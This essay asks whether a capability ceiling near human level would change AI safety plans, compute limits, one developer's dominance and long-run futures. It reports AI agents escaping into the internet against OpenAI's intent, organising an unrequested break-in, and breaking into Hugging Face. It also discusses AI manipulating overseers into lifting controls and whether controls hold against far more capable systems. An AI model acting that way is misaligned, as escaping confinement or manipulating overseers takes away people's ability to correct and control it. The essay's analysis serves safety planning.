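A ceiling matters to a plan only if AI could reach it while the plan is still in use. Most physical limits are too high for AI to reach that soon. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), cites Lloyd's limit on Moore's law and a looser one of 600 years, and concludes that neither affects when AI will match skilled people. But a ceiling could matter much sooner if it lies close to human ability or if governments create one by limiting computing power. It could also matter for plans meant to last for centuries.

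### If AI stopped near human ability

Walsh suggested that intelligence may have natural limits, but he gave no way to test this. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor give one in Knight Columbia's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing but doubt that AI will far outperform people at most real work. Chess programs beat people because chess rewards fast calculation, which few other tasks need. In many fields, chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled people are already close to that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

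If they are right, an AI couldn't predict its overseers' moves much better than the overseers could predict its moves, and it couldn't easily persuade them to give it more power. It would be much easier to control, whether it reached the ceiling in a month or a decade.

The forecasting website Metaculus tests the first prediction by giving the same questions to ten professional forecasters and to the ten best AI bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots clearly lost in the second quarter of 2025, scoring −20.03. In early 2026 they scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, which is too close to zero to show that the professionals were better as a team, although four of them beat every individual bot.

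*AI is Not Normal Technology* says the predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. The tournament doesn't settle this yet, because an AI that was going to surpass human forecasters would also match them at some point. In July 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* said that on the current trend, bots would be well ahead of the best people within a year, and it expected a decisive answer after two years.

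Even a lasting tie between people and AI would be hard to interpret. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss, so forecasters of very different ability would tie at that task. To recognise a ceiling on ability, researchers need to know how well a perfect forecaster would have done, and one way to find out is to use a game. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes work by the Forecasting Research Institute with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay many times from the same saved position to see how often each outcome occurs. If people and AI both gave probabilities that matched those frequencies, chance would explain the tie. If both fell equally short, and larger models and more training didn't help, that would be evidence of a ceiling near human ability.

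Mathematics provides the best evidence against a ceiling at the human level. Besides the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, AI has produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions this proof and another showing that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in a finite time. These results make a general limit at the human level very unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence about forecasting, persuasion or political strategy. Chance plays no part in whether a theorem is true, and a computer can check every step of a proof, so AI can practise mathematics without waiting for events in the world. The paper, whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, leaves open whether AI progress will soon level off near human ability.

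Hacking is more like mathematics than forecasting, because an attack either works or fails. Genewein and colleagues also mention an AI that found and confirmed nearly a thousand weaknesses in Linux that would let an ordinary user take over a machine. A ceiling on how persuasive AI can get wouldn't make such an AI safe.

AI could also stay near or below human level at some research tasks and far exceed it at the rest. In Tadepalli's model, if people still do a share u of the tasks, research output can't exceed (1/u)^(1/(1−σ)) times what they could achieve without AI. Here σ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another.

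| Share of tasks that AI can't do | Limit if no task can make up for another (σ = 0) | Limit with moderate substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2-fold | 6-fold |
| A tenth | 10-fold | 370-fold |
| A hundredth | 100-fold | about 140,000-fold |

A ceiling on a few tasks would do little to hold back AI research, unless those tasks were essential and nothing could substitute for them.

Large groups of AIs, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face, would also remain dangerous even if each AI's intelligence had a ceiling. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grows tenfold a year for ten years, people could run ten billion AIs for every one they can run today.

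Planners would also need to be very confident that the ceiling exists. For example, a safeguard might be worth ten times its cost if AI can far surpass people, and nothing if it can't. That safeguard is worth paying for unless the chance of a near-human ceiling is above 90%. A tie in one forecasting tournament can't justify that much confidence. Expert forecasts can't either, since Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematical questions, by the end of the year.

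### Safety methods that work only up to a point

Some safety methods work only while people can understand what an AI is doing. If AI could never go far beyond human experts, developers could test these methods on AI at that ceiling and then keep using them. Otherwise, developers need methods that keep working as AI improves, or they have to replace each method before it stops working.

Google DeepMind's plan assumes that AI won't stop improving when it matches the most capable person at a task. In chess, for example, the best program had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. That gap implies an expected score of 98.8% for the program. DeepMind's researchers also looked for a principled reason why AI would stop at the human level and found none, though they admit they may have missed one.

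Under this assumption, DeepMind expects that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety, because people couldn't keep up. It also expects the handover to be a period of higher risk, when people have to make decisions quickly and need efficient ways to check the AI's research. If AI were known to stop at the human level, people could keep doing this research themselves.

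The Knight Columbia essay recommends methods from computer security and engineering. Companies can give an AI access only to what it needs, audit it regularly, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them just by improving its own design. They conclude that people needn't worry as much about how fast capabilities grow.

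However, an AI that improves its design may become better at getting around outside limits. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in 2026 although the company had meant to keep them offline. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that control is enough without alignment. Both sides could accept outside controls on present systems, but they disagree about whether those controls would hold against AI far more capable than the people who designed them. This disagreement matters only if the ceiling is high enough for such AI to exist.

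Persuasion matters here because an AI that can manipulate its overseers could get them to lift the controls. Existing tests can't show where the ceiling on this ability is. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in one set of tests, people only had to say whether they believed a claim or, at most, give up a £20 bonus to charity. An engineer who disabled a safety system would risk far more.

Suppose an alignment method works on AI with up to a hundred times today's effective compute. If software improves sixfold a year and nothing else changes, AI passes that limit in 2.6 years. At ten times that pace, it takes three months. A ceiling at that limit would make the method permanently sufficient, but a ceiling of a thousand times today's effective compute would help only if developers could extend the method by another factor of ten. Developers would also have to know roughly where the ceiling was,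 since otherwise they would have no reason to stop looking for better methods.

A few methods work no matter how capable the AI is. A proof-checking program, for example, accepts only valid steps. Developers could use one to verify that software has a particular property, but they would still have to specify the right property, and nobody knows how to express "this AI will not harm people" as a theorem.

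### Limits on computing power

A government could impose a ceiling by limiting the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. But better software gets more out of the same computing power, so the limit would weaken over time. It would hold permanently only if software ran out of room for improvement first.

Genewein and colleagues divide the growth of effective compute into three parts. Better chips contribute about 1.5-fold a year, higher spending on chips 2.5-fold, and better algorithms 3-fold on a cautious estimate. Together these give 11-fold growth a year, which they round down to 10-fold. If AI became dangerous at a thousand times today's effective compute, it would reach that level in three years. A law that froze training runs at their present size would leave only the growth from algorithms. Reaching the dangerous level would then take 6.3 years at threefold growth a year, or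 3.9 years at the sixfold growth that Ho and colleagues estimated. If algorithms improved ten times as fast as that, it would take less than five months.

The law can work permanently only if the best possible software cannot produce a dangerous AI within the limit. The next table assumes that today's largest training runs use 10^27 operations and that one AI chip performs 10^15 a second. The last three rows show the bottom, middle and top of the software estimate by Davidson and colleagues.

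| Room for software improvement, in orders of magnitude | Largest training run that is always safe | Time for this run on one AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^27 operations | 32,000 years |
| 9 | 10^21 | 12 days |
| 13 | 10^17 | under 2 minutes |
| 17 | 10^13 | a hundredth of a second |

No government could stop people from using a single chip for two minutes, or even for twelve days. If the software ceiling is anywhere in this range, limits on computing power can only work temporarily. The table probably understates how well permanent limits could work, because some software improvements seem to work much better in large training runs than in small ones. But a person's lifetime of learning takes only about 10^24 operations, so physics doesn't rule out human-level AI in a training run a thousandth the size of today's largest.

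Better software has already let developers train more capable models with less compute. GPT-4 did only slightly better than random guessing on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that within 18 months the best reasoning models had overtaken PhD-level experts. One of those models, r1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reportedly used only about a quarter of GPT-4's training compute.

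Limits on training also don't stop existing capabilities from spreading. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If chips stopped improving and software alone cut the cost threefold a year, the cost would still fall to about $17,000 in ten years.

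A limit would last longer if it also covered the experiments that lead to better software. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, if labour and chips matter equally, cutting the chips for research by 90% would reduce research input to about a third, so progress would slow but not stop. Unless a government has strong evidence that software is nearly as good as it can get, it should therefore treat any such limit as temporary and decide in advance how to use the time it gains.

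### From a temporary lead to lasting dominance

Whether one AI developer could dominate all the others depends on both the speed of progress and the ceiling. A developer's lead in capability depends on how many months ahead it is and how fast AI is improving. If software efficiency grows sixfold a year, a six-month lead makes the leader's software 2.4 times as efficient as its nearest rival's. At ten times that pace, the advantage is about 7,800-fold. The centuries-long lead in weapons that Cotra describes depends on this kind of multiplication. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because it widens the gap between a leader and a rival only a few months behind.

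A ceiling lets the rival catch up. If software has 13 orders of magnitude of improvement left and improves at ten times the sixfold pace, the leader reaches the ceiling after 20 months and the rival after 26. From then on, their software is equally good. The rival would catch up after 20 months if 9 orders of magnitude were left, and after 32 months if 17 were left.

The leader might not need that long. If it could make its position permanent within a year, the rival would have to catch up before then. At this pace, the rival could do that only if the ceiling were less than four orders of magnitude up, far below the range that Davidson and colleagues consider likely. At the ordinary sixfold pace, the gap never exceeds 2.4-fold, so the ceiling makes little difference.

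Some researchers doubt that even a large advantage in computing would be enough for a decisive advantage. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defines a decisive advantage as having an effective answer to every possible move by an opponent. Predicting an opponent's moves gets much harder the further ahead one looks. If each extra step doubles the work, a 7,800-fold computing advantage lets the leader look only 13 steps further. However, a country with much better weapons might win without predicting its enemy's moves.

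Takahashi also accepts that a brief advantage could become permanent by luck, which he calls a "frozen accident". The leader might, for example, gain control of the world's chip supply before anyone else caught up. Followers can therefore rely on a ceiling only if they are confident of reaching it before the leader can shut them out. Shortening the lead works regardless of where the ceiling is. Cutting it from six months to three would reduce the 7,800-fold advantage to 88-fold.

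### Plans for centuries

For a plan that covers the next few centuries, the level of capability AI finally reaches matters much more than the few years or decades it takes to get there. Once everybody has the best possible software and chips, nobody can get ahead by improving them. An AI's power then depends mainly on how much matter and energy it controls. The Sun gives off far more energy than solar panels on Earth could capture, so an agreement about who may use that energy could affect the balance of power more than any company's lead today.

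Long-run plans also shouldn't assume that AI can do everything. Genewein and colleagues caution that even AI far beyond human level might never cure ageing, surround the Sun with solar collectors or restore the climate. A plan that depends on one of these achievements can work only if the ceiling is high enough to allow it. Most such decisions can wait until people know more about the ceiling. The exceptions are those that are hard to reverse, such as giving one company or government permanent rights to resources in space.

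### Do physical limits decide who holds power?

Takahashi proposed a way to sort the possible futures in Japanese in 2018, and his English translation appeared in 2023. In his framework, the constraints on AI determine which of four futures comes about:

| Future | What happens | Why it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | AI stays below human level and never works without instructions | Developers can't build autonomous AI at a realistic cost |
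| Ecosystem | Many AIs depend on one another, and people can't switch them off | AI stops improving before any one system can dominate |
| Multipolar | Several AIs become powerful, but none dominates | Treaties, politics or rivalry hold each of them back |
| Singleton | One AI dominates all others | It overcomes or avoids every constraint |

Two of his six constraints, the energy needed for computing and the speed of light, come directly from physics. The other four concern how autonomous AI can become, whether it can redesign itself, how quickly it can improve its hardware, and how large an advantage it needs over its rivals.

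The energy constraint starts from Landauer's principle. An AI with a fixed amount of memory has to erase something old to store something new. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, turn this into a limit on learning. If an AI learns I bits about its surroundings in each cycle of operation and releases heat Q, then

I ≤ Q/(kT ln 2).

An AI can therefore learn no more bits per joule than Landauer's principle would let it erase. This limit holds only if Q includes the heat from preparing blank memory, because an AI given memory that was already blank could copy information into it reversibly, with almost no heat. Quantum computers also need blank memory, so they face the same limit when that heat is included.

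This limit is far too high to determine which of the four futures occurs. At the limit, learning a terabyte would take only about 2 × 10^-8 joules. Takahashi and Hayashi describe the limit as far beyond current hardware, and they warn that bits per joule is not a universal score for intelligence. The limit also doesn't restrict how much energy an AI can obtain.

Takahashi's own figures on energy lead to a similar conclusion. He estimates that the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second on 10 watts, and that an ordinary digital computer must lose at least about 10^-18 joules per calculation. At that minimum, a machine could match the brain on a hundredth of a watt, and a one-gigawatt power plant could run 100 billion such machines. He acknowledges that thermodynamics may not be a fundamental limit, because reversible computers could avoid much of the loss, and he considers the speed of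 light a much stricter limit.

On Earth, the speed of light isn't a serious obstacle either. Takahashi puts the brain's response time at about a tenth of a second. Light could travel halfway round the planet in 67 milliseconds, so a single AI spread across the Earth could in principle react about as quickly as a person.

The main turning points in the framework depend more on engineering and politics than on physics. The ceiling future requires that AI never work without human instructions, which has looked unlikely since OpenAI's agents organised a break-in that nobody had asked for. Takahashi suggests that designers' ability to limit AI's tendency to acquire resources may determine whether the future is multipolar or a singleton.

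Physics would matter more to a civilisation spread across space. A signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. An AI controlling several star systems would have to let its local copies make most decisions without consulting it, however capable it was.
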